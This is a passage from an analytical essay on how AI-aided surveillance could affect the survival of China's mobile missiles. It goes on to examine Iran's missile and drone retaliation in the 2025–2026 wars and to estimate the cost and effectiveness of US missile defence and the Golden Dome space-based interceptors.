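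| Continuous | 1 min | 16 min | 11 km | 360 km² | about 13 |

Faster analysis saves 19 minutes in every case. This reduces the search area by less than a quarter when satellite images are taken four hours apart, but by almost four-fifths when coverage is continuous. AI image analysis is therefore most useful to a state that already has many satellites.

A real truck can't drive at full speed in every direction. If it has to stay on one road without junctions, after 16 minutes it could be anywhere on a 21-kilometre stretch, which four warheads would cover. The United States would then need 528 warheads to cover China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers. At 13 warheads per launcher it would need 1,716, nearly all of the roughly 1,800 it has deployed, which would leave few for the silos.

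These numbers assume that a missile cannot change its aim after launch. If the attacker could correct the aim two minutes before impact, the truck would have time to move only 1.3 kilometres, and one warhead would be enough. This would require a manoeuvring warhead, continuous tracking and a communications link that China could not jam. If an AI leader could field all three, mobility would lose most of its value.

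A tracking system must also distinguish missile launchers from other trucks. Suppose 100,000 heavy vehicles are on the roads and a classifier wrongly labels 1 per cent of the ordinary ones as launchers. It would produce about 1,000 false targets alongside the 132 real ones. A second sensor with the same error rate, but whose errors were unrelated to the first's, would cut the false targets to about 10. Bracken therefore expects no single sensor to deliver a breakthrough. In his account, AI would direct and combine many sources, including satellites, drones, hacked computers and tracked phones.

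### The price of a radar constellation

MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, studied the problem in much more detail. He designed constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations of how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled an attacker who was unsure of each launcher's position and used weapons to cover the area where it could be, against both an equally strong rival and a weaker one. A constellation that could track launchers would need at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost roughly a few hundred billion dollars.

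That price may already be out of date. At $200 billion for 50 satellites, each would cost $4 billion, and small satellites have become much cheaper. In a review of five emerging technologies, Fetter and Sankaran compare a French camera satellite of the late 1980s that cost $200 million with a current one that costs less than $5 million and takes far more detailed images. The cost of reaching low orbit fell from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. A radar satellite needs much more power than a camera satellite, so its price may not fall as far. But an AI leader that automated design and manufacturing could lower the price further, and China would be unwise to rely on high satellite costs for protection.

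It is not publicly known how well American radar satellites can follow trucks in 2026. Bracken describes the major powers' plans for hunting mobile missiles as highly secret. Fetter and Sankaran report that the US Space Development Agency has begun launching large constellations of small satellites. These mainly support conventional forces, but a rival might reasonably fear for its nuclear launchers. The older studies' findings on price and coverage are therefore best treated as historical. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraqi launchers, but its sensors were much poorer than those since used to hunt Iranian launchers.

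### Hiding the trucks

MacDonald's other main finding depends less on the cost of satellites. He concluded that radar constellations were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles significantly, because several countermeasures were cheap or already available.

Decoys multiply the attacker's targets. If each Chinese launcher had four decoys that no sensor could distinguish from it, even the favourable case of four warheads per truck would require 2,640 warheads. A good decoy has to look like a real launcher to radar and cameras and move like one, with the usual escort vehicles. AI could help either the attacker or the defender, as it can at sea.

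Tunnels hide a launcher from satellites completely. Kristensen and colleagues think that, with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, no adversary could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles. But a launcher has to come out to fire, and an attacker that knows where the entrances are can watch them or try to bury them. China therefore needs many exits, including some that its enemy has not found.

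The U.S. Department of Defense believes that China is probably developing jammers against radar satellites. It also reports that China has deployed several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites. A dazzling laser blinds a satellite's cameras but not its radar, which requires a jammer. Jamming reveals that there is something nearby to protect, so a jammer has to cover a wide area to be of much use. An adversary might also take a sudden attack on its satellites as the beginning of a war.

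Dispersal carries a similar danger. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it is meant to protect them from. But if China leaves the launchers in their garrisons to avoid alarming anyone, an attacker can destroy them without having to search for them. For this reason, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to prepare.

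Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. This forecast is plausible for roughly equal rivals. If the United States could design and build new sensors several times faster than China, tunnels and decoys might have to protect China's mobile launchers for years while China caught up.

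### Launch on warning and war by mistake

China could also save its silo missiles by launching them on warning, before the attack arrives. The U.S. Department of Defense believes that China is working towards this, under the name "early warning counterstrike". Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack. In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, a skill that launching on warning requires.

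Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They say China may want to be able to launch quickly in a crisis without committing itself to launch on warning, and they see little evidence that it has abandoned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

Launch on warning works best against slow attacks. An ICBM from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, which would leave Chinese leaders about 25 minutes after the alert. A submarine-launched missile that arrives in 10 minutes would leave them about six, and Pimpale estimates that they need at least 15 to assess the situation and order a launch. In the earlier model, launch on warning raises s, each missile's chance of surviving, if the warning comes in time. But it makes all the silos depend on the same satellites, radars and communications, which raises c, the chance that one failure disables the whole force.

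The greatest danger of launching on warning is starting a war by mistake. Leaders have to decide within minutes, before any explosion has confirmed that the attack is real, and they cannot call the missiles back. Early-warning systems have produced several false alarms. Even if the chance that leaders would believe a false alarm were only one in a thousand each year, it would add up to about 3 per cent over thirty years. The chance would presumably be much higher during a conventional war, with real missiles in the air and satellites under attack. The DF-26 adds to the danger because it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and an enemy could mistake one for the other.

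The United States and Russia can also launch before an attack lands, and both call this ability stabilising. Wu (2022), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, considers it extremely unlikely that a conventional war between China and the United States would turn nuclear by accident, as long as both exercise restraint. He examined the pressure to use weapons before losing them, and accidental and unauthorised launches. But he published this when the new silo fields were still under construction, and China's older practices made accidents less likely.

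The most important of these habits is storing warheads away from missiles. According to El Cronista, the Stockholm institute estimates that only about 34 Chinese warheads are deployed. A missile without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war on a false alarm, but it also cannot retaliate on warning. China will have to give up some of this safety if it wants to launch its silo missiles in time. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi Jinping, who has purged the leadership of the missile force, would hand over the warheads in normal circumstances. He would have a strong reason to reconsider if a rival became much better at finding mobile launchers. An AI lead could therefore make an accidental war more likely long before it made a disarming strike possible.

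China can credibly deter a narrower range of threats with this force than its size suggests. Its stated policy is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Chinese officials have privately said that they might also respond with nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit their nuclear forces, which helps to deter an attacker that hopes to disarm China without using nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense has judged that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the survival of Communist Party rule.

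## Iran's missiles and drones: a retaliatory force hunted in war

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it has tried to deter its enemies with conventional missiles and drones. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours further strikes on Iran, calls ballistic missiles the backbone of the country's deterrence strategy. Iran started building them during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, to deter missile attacks on its cities and to make up for an air force that sanctions had left outdated. By 2025 Iran was relying on them for the harder task of keeping Israel and the United States from attacking its nuclear sites and its government.

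Iran's missiles and drones twice failed to deter an attack. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and fought Iran for twelve days. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran replied the next day by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran claimed six hits, while Qatar said defenders had intercepted 13. Nobody was killed, and a ceasefire followed within a day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked together, killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei in the opening strikes, and said they wanted regime change.

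These wars are the nearest thing so far to a real test of non-nuclear punishment against opponents with better AI. The test is imperfect because the attackers also had far better aircraft and intelligence.

### Why the threat did not deter

Iran's threat to retaliate was credible, since it had already fired on Israel twice in 2024. The weak part of its deterrent, in the earlier model, was the damage it could do. Iranian strikes killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025, which was painful but bearable for a government that believed it was removing a nuclear threat. The June war also let Israel and the United States see how Iran's forces performed, as Wohlstetter had warned an attacker could, and it may have lowered their estimate of the harm they would suffer in a second war.

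The missile force also raised what the attackers expected to gain by striking. According to FDD, Israel estimated before the June war that Iran would have 8,000 to 10,000 ballistic missiles within two to three years, enough to overwhelm the region's defences. Destroying the missile programme was a central aim of the 2026 attack. A retaliatory force that is growing but not yet large enough to deter gives a rival a reason to strike early.

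The missiles may have deterred some attacks, though attacks that never happened leave little evidence. There were also signs of restraint during the war. In March 2026 President Trump threatened to bomb Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours. Iran threatened the region's energy and desalination plants in return, and Trump postponed the strikes. He said talks were under way, which Iran denied, so it is unclear how much Iran's threat influenced the postponement.

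### Hunting the launchers

Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes* cites pre-war estimates that Iran had about 2,900 ballistic missiles and 470 launchers (trucks and fixed sites), or roughly six missiles for each launcher. Destroying a launcher was therefore more useful to the attackers than destroying a missile.

They did this much faster than the coalition that hunted Iraqi launchers in 1991. On 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, the Israeli chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that only a third of Iran's launchers still worked. The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) reports Israel's assessment that airstrikes had destroyed about a third of some 500 launchers and damaged another third too badly to use.

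Part of the explanation is that Iran had to keep firing. A launch gives away the launcher's position, and the attackers had aircraft close enough to strike it. According to JINSA, an American think tank that follows Israel's security, Iran would lose its remaining launchers faster if it kept firing, but if it held its fire, the launchers would be harder to find and have much less influence on the war.

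Iran also kept launchers in tunnel complexes known as "missile cities". The tunnels hid the launchers from satellites and protected them from most bombs, but the attackers knew where many of the entrances were and collapsed them. According to Israel Hayom (2026), they later targeted bulldozers and other engineering equipment. Iran's experience supports the concern about China's tunnels, whose usefulness also depends on having exits the attacker hasn't found.

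The published figures disagree mainly over whether a buried launcher counts as lost. Israel Hayom explains that Israel writes off launchers trapped in the tunnels, whereas American intelligence still counts them. The Israeli figures in the table come from The Algemeiner, Israel Hayom and FDD. The American figures come from Stewart, Ali and colleagues' *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (2026), Israel Hayom, Business Standard, Israel National News' *Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026) and i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026).

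| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Israeli | About 160 of 500 working | – |
| 27 March | American | – | A third certainly destroyed, another third probably damaged or buried |
| Early April | Israeli | 20–25% working | Just over 1,000 left of the 2,500 that could reach Israel |
| Early April | American | About 50% intact, including buried ones | – |
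| Late April | American | About 60% usable | Up to 70% once Iran has dug out its stores |
| Early May | American | About 75% of mobile launchers | About 70% |
| November | American | – | 1,500–2,500 |

All of these are claims by a party to the war, most of them from unnamed officials. The American figures rose during April largely because Iran dug out buried launchers. It recovered about 100 in the days after the ceasefire of 8 April, according to Business Standard, citing The New York Times. (Half of 470 launchers plus 100 would be about 71 per cent, not 60, so the numbers don't quite fit.) Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told the Senate in May that reports of 70 per cent were "not accurate", but gave no figure of his own. FDD adds that the 70 per cent apparently included cruise missiles. It estimates that Iran lost a third to a half of its ballistic missiles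 and about half its launchers, which is a reasonable middle position given how little anyone outside the two governments can check.

So a large part of the force survived nearly 40 days of bombing by two of the world's strongest air forces. But Cooper said the strikes had damaged or destroyed more than 85 per cent of the industry that makes Iran's ballistic missiles, drones and naval weapons, and Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, expects Iran to have difficulty replacing what it lost. Iran was nevertheless rebuilding its stockpile by November, according to American officials cited by i24NEWS. The officials also conceded that the exact number was difficult to track, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

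It is much less clear how much AI contributed to the hunt. In an interview with War on the Rocks, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Palantir's chief technology officer went further and called the campaign the first large-scale combat operation in which AI played a central role, though he has an obvious interest in saying so because Palantir sells such software to the Pentagon. Once a launch was detected, faster analysis probably helped the attackers hit the truck before it had gone far. But by the end of March the United States was confident enough of its control of the air to fly B-52 bombers over Iran, and an attacker that can keep aircraft overhead depends less on software than one that has to track trucks deep inside China by satellite.

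### What Iran still fired

Iran retaliated even though its leadership had been killed. The first strikes hit three gatherings of senior officials within half a minute, and cyberattacks cut Iran's internet connectivity to as little as 1 per cent of normal. Following a decentralised plan, Iranian units launched missiles and drones within hours. The risk that a single cause would disable many units at once turned out to be low.

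However, decentralisation also made Iran's assurances less reliable. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for attacks on them, blamed miscommunication in the ranks, and said that Iran would spare them unless the United States attacked from their territory. The attacks continued. Schelling's condition that the target must see how to make the pain stop is hard to meet when the person giving the assurance does not control the missiles.

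Iran's rate of fire fell quickly. The defence analyst AJ Jaff counted 480 ballistic missiles and 720 drones on the first day, and 40 missiles and 60 drones a day by about 10 March, a drop of 92 per cent for both. On 19 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the drop in missile attacks on American forces at 90 per cent. The Soufan Center (2026) points out that such figures measure what Iran launched, not what the strikes destroyed. On the first day Iran fired about one missile per launcher. By 11 March, if Israel was right that 160 launchers still worked, Iran was firing one missile a day for every four of them. Lost launchers therefore account for only part of the decline. The surviving crews were also firing less often, because they were hiding, saving missiles or unable to reload.

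By 6 April Iran had fired 2,108 ballistic missiles and 4,962 drones, according to JINSA data reported by Business Standard. After the first day, this averages about 44 missiles and 115 drones a day. The missile rate stayed roughly level after the initial collapse, while drone attacks must have picked up again, which fits FDD's account that Iran relied on drones towards the end to save missiles. The totals are open to dispute. FDD estimates that Iran launched 2,200 to 2,400 missiles in all four rounds of fighting between 2024 and 2026, which would leave at most 300 for the three earlier rounds, so JINSA and FDD probably count differently.

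Ryan Bohl, an analyst at the risk consultancy RANE, told The New Arab that Iran could have kept firing 10 to 20 missiles a day for at least a few more months. He did not know whether this would have exhausted the region's air defences.

Fewer than a third of the missiles went to Israel, or more than 650 by the April ceasefire, according to i24NEWS's *Under the rubble*. Iranian strikes have killed 26 people in Israel over the whole war, nine of them in one strike on Beit Shemesh on 1 March. Most of the other missiles were aimed at American bases and Arab states around the Gulf. Iran hit radars early, including at least one that guided an American missile-defence battery, which made later missiles more likely to get through. The Wall Street Journal reviewed satellite images and found damage to 274 structures at 24 American military sites in the first six months. Estimates of the repair bill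 range from $5 billion to $15 billion. By late October the Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American military deaths.

Missiles that defenders shot down also depleted their stock of interceptors. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate that between February and July the United States used about 65 per cent of the 2,330 Patriot interceptors it had at the start, or roughly 1,500. In August, Trump reportedly called off a planned major attack because of a shortage of interceptors. If so, the missiles did eventually deter one attack, by using up the defences that had made attacking Iran seem an acceptable risk.

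### Hormuz and the data centres of the Gulf

Iran did more economic damage at sea. Before the war, most of the Gulf's oil exports left through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage along Iran's southern coast. Iranian forces attacked a few tankers in the first days and threatened to burn any ship that tried to pass. About 150 freight ships stopped, and the largest disruption of oil supply in history followed.

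Closing the strait took very little firepower compared with the missile campaign, because a modest chance of losing a ship is enough to keep shipowners away. Monitors recorded 136 maritime security incidents between February and mid-November, about one every two days, and at the end of that period commercial traffic was still some 65 per cent below its pre-war level. Iran used drones, mines and small boats, which are easier to replace than ballistic missiles. A CNN report from early April, carried by KQ2, cited American intelligence that thousands of Iran's drones and a large share of its coastal cruise missiles were intact, partly because the air campaign had not concentrated on the coast.

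The threat to close the strait has since weakened somewhat, because the United States has found ways to reduce the harm. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, roughly 80 per cent of the pre-war level, and that two-thirds of this went through the strait in convoys protected by American forces. But the convoys are expensive for the navy to maintain, and Iran continues to lay mines.

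The United States also answered in kind by blockading Iranian ports from 13 April. It lifted the blockade in June under a short-lived agreement and restored it in July. According to Admiral Cooper, the blockade had prevented Iran from exporting $25 billion of crude oil by October. The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that Iranian consumer prices rose 85.8 per cent in the year to late November. Iran can impose costs on the world economy, but its own much smaller economy has to bear heavier costs.

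Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the blockade an act of war on American television and named American-owned AI data centres in the Gulf as targets. Data centres suit a weaker attacker because they cannot move, contain very expensive equipment, and depend on outside power and cooling. Attacking them would also let Iran strike at the source of its opponent's technical lead, which some proposals for deterring rival AI projects also aim to do. However, most American computing capacity is in the United States, out of Iran's reach, so losing the Gulf sites would hurt their owners and host governments much more than it would slow American AI.

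### Whether the costs changed American terms

American aims have changed. On the first day, Trump said the purpose of the war was regime change. Washington later sought a nuclear agreement and the reopening of the strait, which had been open before the war. The memorandum that the two presidents signed on 17 June lifted both blockades. By Iran's account of the draft, Tehran would promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and could dilute its highly enriched uranium inside Iran. Washington had earlier wanted the uranium sent abroad, so this was a real concession if the Iranian account is accurate.

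The agreement collapsed on 8 July after about three weeks, when Iran attacked three commercial ships and the United States bombed some 80 targets in response. Bargaining over the strait still resumed. In late July, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reported that Iran still insisted on ships using a route under its control. By August, the US administration seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, in the hope that Tehran would eventually give way on its nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) describes talks in September about reopening the strait in exchange for an end to the blockade.

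None of these talks had produced a settlement by early December. IBTimes UK reports that Trump then said the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, promised to inflict enough harm that the blockade no longer benefited "the enemy". Days earlier, an adviser to the new supreme leader had said that Iran would neither reopen the strait nor let the blockade continue, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran rules out Hormuz reopening, rejects US blockade* (2026). The Times of Israel quotes Ahmad Zeidabadi, an Iranian analyst who reads such threats as a sign that the blockade is working. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, expects Iran to keep attacking ships until Trump backs down, accepts a deal or loosens the blockade.

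This record shows at most that Iran's retaliation made Washington willing, for some months, to offer terms it would not have considered in February. Even that change is hard to attribute to retaliation alone, because the Iranian government did not collapse under bombing and its army did not defect, so regime change would have been a difficult aim to keep anyway. High fuel prices did hurt Trump at home. In October he promised not to resume strikes before the election. His party lost both houses of Congress in November, and 74 per cent of voters in an exit poll called the war a crucial or major factor in their vote.

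Retaliation also lost Iran some useful goodwill. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back at Iran after it attacked them, and in late March they were reportedly urging Trump to continue the war. A weaker state that cannot reach its main enemy's homeland has to hurt that enemy's allies instead, and they may respond by joining the war.

### What carries over to nuclear forces

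Almost all of this would have been different if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads. By about 10 March Iran's rate of fire had fallen by more than 90 per cent and its conventional campaign was in serious trouble, but it was still launching about 40 ballistic missiles a day. Even if defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile, the chance that at least one of the 40 would get through was over 98 per cent, and one nuclear warhead on Tel Aviv would have done more harm than all the missiles fired in the war.

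Hunting launchers would also be harder against a nuclear force. Iran's 470 or so launchers had fired 2,108 missiles by 6 April, an average of more than four each, and every launch exposed the crew to attack. A nuclear launcher might have to fire only once, so its crew could stay hidden until then. Tunnels would protect a nuclear force better too. A launcher trapped under rubble can't help in a week of conventional fighting, but a nuclear state could dig it out and retaliate ten days later. To prevent that, the attacker would have to watch every entrance and keep bombing until the state gave up.

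But the survival of half of Iran's launchers does not show that half of a nuclear force would survive. The United States and Israel did not need to destroy every launcher before it could fire, and they spent much of their opening effort on leaders, air defences and other targets. Against a nuclear state, an attacker would concentrate on the launchers from the start and might use nuclear weapons to destroy them. Most nuclear states outside the great powers also have far fewer launchers than Iran had. If each of 20 single-missile launchers had a one-in-three chance of surviving, and each surviving missile had a one-in-ten chance of penetrating the defences, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 49 per cent.

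The wars show that possessing nuclear weapons does not protect a state from conventional retaliation. The United States has thousands of warheads and Israel is widely believed to have at least 90, yet Iran fired at both. Its leaders had just heard Trump say he meant to remove them from power, so they had little reason to think that holding back would save them. The wars cannot show whether a nuclear-armed Iran would have deterred the attack, because both attackers knew it had no nuclear weapons.

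## Missile defence and small nuclear arsenals: North Korea and Golden Dome

Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, so Israel and the United States could tolerate the ones that got through. A single North Korean missile with a nuclear warhead could destroy much of an American city. To escape retaliation, the United States would have to stop every missile North Korea fired. But North Korea's arsenal is small, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that would in principle stop missiles from any country. In the earlier model, such a shield lowers t, the chance that a surviving weapon penetrates the defences.

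A defender can try to intercept a ballistic missile in three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, the first few minutes, the engines burn brightly and the missile has not yet released its warheads. In midcourse, the warheads coast through space for perhaps 20 minutes, often among decoys. In the terminal phase, the warheads fall back through the atmosphere, which strips away light decoys, but the defender has less than 30 seconds to intercept them and each battery protects only a small area. The United States therefore relies on midcourse interception to defend its territory, and Golden Dome would add interceptors in orbit to attack missiles in the boost phase.

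### Four shots at each missile

The existing midcourse defence consists of interceptor rockets in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small spacecraft that steers into the path of a warhead and destroys it by collision. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors and gives each a 55 per cent chance of success.

If North Korea fired 11 missiles with one warhead each, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. If each interceptor independently has a 45 per cent chance of missing, the chance that all four miss is 0.45^4, or about 4 per cent. The chance of stopping all 11 missiles is (1 − 0.45^4)^11, or about 63 per cent, which leaves a 37 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The table shows the results for other attacks and for a better interceptor.

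| Missiles fired | Interceptors per missile | Chance that at least one gets through (55% interceptors) | The same with 80% interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | Under 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 11 | 4 | 37% | 2% |
| 22 | 2 | 99% | 59% |
| 44 | 1 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

US missile defence works well against a handful of missiles but fails quite suddenly as the number grows, because each added missile leaves fewer interceptors for the others. In 2017 Trump put the system's success rate at 97 per cent. Pimpale traces this figure to firing several interceptors at the same warhead. Four interceptors do give about a 96 per cent chance of stopping one missile, but the chance of stopping every missile in a larger attack is lower.

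These figures assume that the shots are independent, which overstates how well the defence would work. Interceptors of the same design have the same sensors and software, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool all four. If there were a one-in-five chance that North Korea had such a decoy, the 37 per cent would rise to about 50 per cent, and extra interceptors would not reduce the risk from the decoy.

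Buying more interceptors is expensive. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* estimated that 40 more interceptors and their silos in Alaska would cost about $5 billion, or $125 million each. The newer Next Generation Interceptor will probably cost more. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* reports that the Pentagon expected to pay $111 million for each one without its silo, and $498 million once development was included.

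Strategists compare these costs using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. Suppose the United States expanded its force from 44 interceptors to 180, for about $17 billion. It could then fire 16 at each of the 11 missiles and would almost certainly stop them all, if the shots were independent. North Korea could restore its 37 per cent chance of getting at least one missile through by building 22 more. The United States would have spent about $770 million for each added missile, and North Korea can almost certainly build one for much less.

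The United States is hundreds of times richer than North Korea, so it could afford to spend fifty dollars on defence for every dollar North Korea spends on missiles. To keep up, North Korea would have to find the engines, launchers and warheads for a force three times as large. The same spending ratio would be ruinous for the United States against China or Russia.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of reach

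Golden Dome revives an old plan to put interceptors in space. In 1987, the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative produced a design called Brilliant Pebbles, in which thousands of small satellites would ram missiles as they climbed. The United States cancelled it in 1993, but launching satellites has since become much cheaper.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calculated how many of these satellites the United States would need in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. They adapted a 1990 model by Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who both supported Brilliant Pebbles.

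The main difficulty is that a satellite in low orbit cannot stay over North Korea. It circles the earth in about an hour and a half, and at any moment nearly all the others are over oceans or other countries. The number that the United States must launch to keep one in range depends on three quantities:

- **Burn time** is how long the missile's engines run. An interceptor should arrive before they stop, because the missile then becomes much harder to see and can release its warheads.
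- **Release time** is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. Sensors have to detect the missile, and a computer or a person has to decide that it is a threat and choose an interceptor.
- **Interceptor speed** determines how far the interceptor can travel in the time that is left.

In the North Korean case, the missile burns for 100 seconds and the interceptor leaves after 30, so it has 70 seconds. At 4 kilometres per second it can reach a missile up to 280 kilometres away. The satellites, however, are spread over a band of the earth that stretches as far north and south of the equator as the northern edge of North Korea. Dividing the area of that band by the area of a circle with a 280-kilometre radius gives the number of satellites needed to keep one within range. For several missiles, the formula is

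N = 4nR² sin(L) / (v·w)²

where n is the number of missiles launched together, R the earth's radius, L the highest latitude covered, v the interceptor's speed and w the time it has to fly. (The full model adds the radius of the launch area to the interceptor's reach, which matters for a large silo field but hardly at all for one North Korean base.)

With four missiles, a radius of 6,378 kilometres and a latitude of 42.9 degrees, the formula gives about 5,650 satellites, close to the 5,646 that Lair and colleagues get. About one in 1,400 would be within reach when the missiles took off. Engineers call this proportion the absentee ratio. Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, has about 10,500 satellites.

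The four missiles represent the launchers that one North Korean base could hold. Lair and colleagues also modelled China's 110 silos at Hami and the 34 silos at Dombarovsky, where Russia is expected to put its new Sarmat missile. The table gives their results for interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres per second, with the initial cost in brackets.

| Release time | North Korea, 4 missiles, 100 s burn | China, 110 missiles, 190 s burn | Russia, 34 missiles, 245 s burn |
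|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 3,830 ($16bn) | 22,985 ($99bn) | 2,420 ($10bn) |
| 30 s | 5,646 ($24bn) | 27,319 ($118bn) | 2,646 ($11bn) |
| 45 s | 9,141 ($39bn) | 33,007 ($142bn) | 2,906 ($13bn) |

The estimate for Russia is surprisingly low because it allows the interceptors an extra 100 seconds after the missile's engines stop. By then, a Sarmat would have released most of its warheads. If the interceptors had to arrive before the engines stopped, the same formula would give about 5,500 interceptors instead of 2,646.

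All these constellations are sized to fire one interceptor at each missile. Firing two would double the number of satellites needed. A constellation big enough for one base would also cover launches from elsewhere in the same band, but stopping eight missiles launched at once from one place would again require twice as many satellites. Missiles fired a minute apart are easier to stop, because the satellites move more than 400 kilometres in that time and bring new interceptors into range.

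A faster interceptor can reach further, but it needs a much bigger rocket. Raising interceptor speed from 4 to 8 kilometres per second reduces the constellation needed against North Korea from 5,646 satellites to 1,413, but increases the mass of each from 715 to 5,420 kilograms. The total cost rises from $24 billion to $34 billion.

Lair and colleagues chose a missile that burns for 100 seconds to show how much burn time matters, and do not claim that North Korea can build one now. American officials put the burn time of its liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 at 289 seconds. The formula's result for North Korea changes greatly with the burn time used.

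| Missile | Burn time | Interceptors for four missiles, 30 s release | 15 s release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | 289 s | about 410 | about 370 |
| As fast as Russia's older Topol | 186 s | about 1,140 | about 950 |
| Fast-burning missile in the study | 100 s | 5,646 | 3,830 |
| Extreme fast-burning missile | 60 s | about 30,700 | about 13,700 |

The United States could field the few hundred interceptors needed to stop four slow missiles. Defence against North Korea is therefore much less hopeless than the study's main example suggests, as long as North Korea keeps using slow missiles. A real interceptor would need a few more seconds than the model allows, because it cannot reach full speed at once and must hit the missile some time before burnout. If it hit later, the warhead could survive the collision and fall short, perhaps on a third country.

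### The price and progress of Golden Dome

Lair and colleagues deliberately assume low prices. They use $1.3 million per interceptor, based on what Brilliant Pebbles was supposed to cost, and about $4,200 per kilogram for launch on a Falcon 9. By comparison, the kill vehicle on a current American ground-based interceptor cost about $60 million in today's money.

The satellites also last only about five years, compared with 20 or more for a ground-based interceptor, because the thin upper atmosphere slows them at such low altitudes. The United States would therefore have to replace a fifth of the constellation every year, at a cost of nearly $5 billion a year in the North Korean case and more than $23 billion in the Chinese one.

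In May 2026, the CBO published a much higher estimate of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system broadly in line with Trump's order, with space-based interceptors accounting for 60 per cent of the cost. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the space layer would have 7,800 satellites, at an average of $22 million each, and could engage ten missiles at once. Keeping that number in orbit for 20 years would require about 30,000 satellites and cost $743 billion. Even then, Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

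Cheaper rockets would not help much at this price. CBO assumes that launch costs fall to $500 per kilogram, at which point they make up less than 5 per cent of the space layer's cost. In the other study, they make up about 70 per cent because the interceptors are so cheap. The two studies therefore differ on whether cheaper launches or cheaper interceptors would save more, and nobody has yet built an interceptor whose price could show which is right.

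The administration estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion. CBO suggests that the planned system may be smaller than the one it priced, or that other parts of the defence budget will pay for some of the system. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors and admits it does not know what Golden Dome will cost.

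By late 2026 the programme's early goals had become more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that the first stage would defend against a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders. This stage is due by 2028 and consists largely of equipment the Pentagon already owns. Technologies not yet ready, such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035.

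The Space Force has contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies for prototype interceptors. In early December, the Russian news site The Insider, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the contest to write the satellite constellation's control software after poor results in the first round. Two more firms lost their part in developing the technology that launches an interceptor from its satellite. One of them, Booz Allen Hamilton, had proposed 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each, which the physicist David Wright considers far too light.

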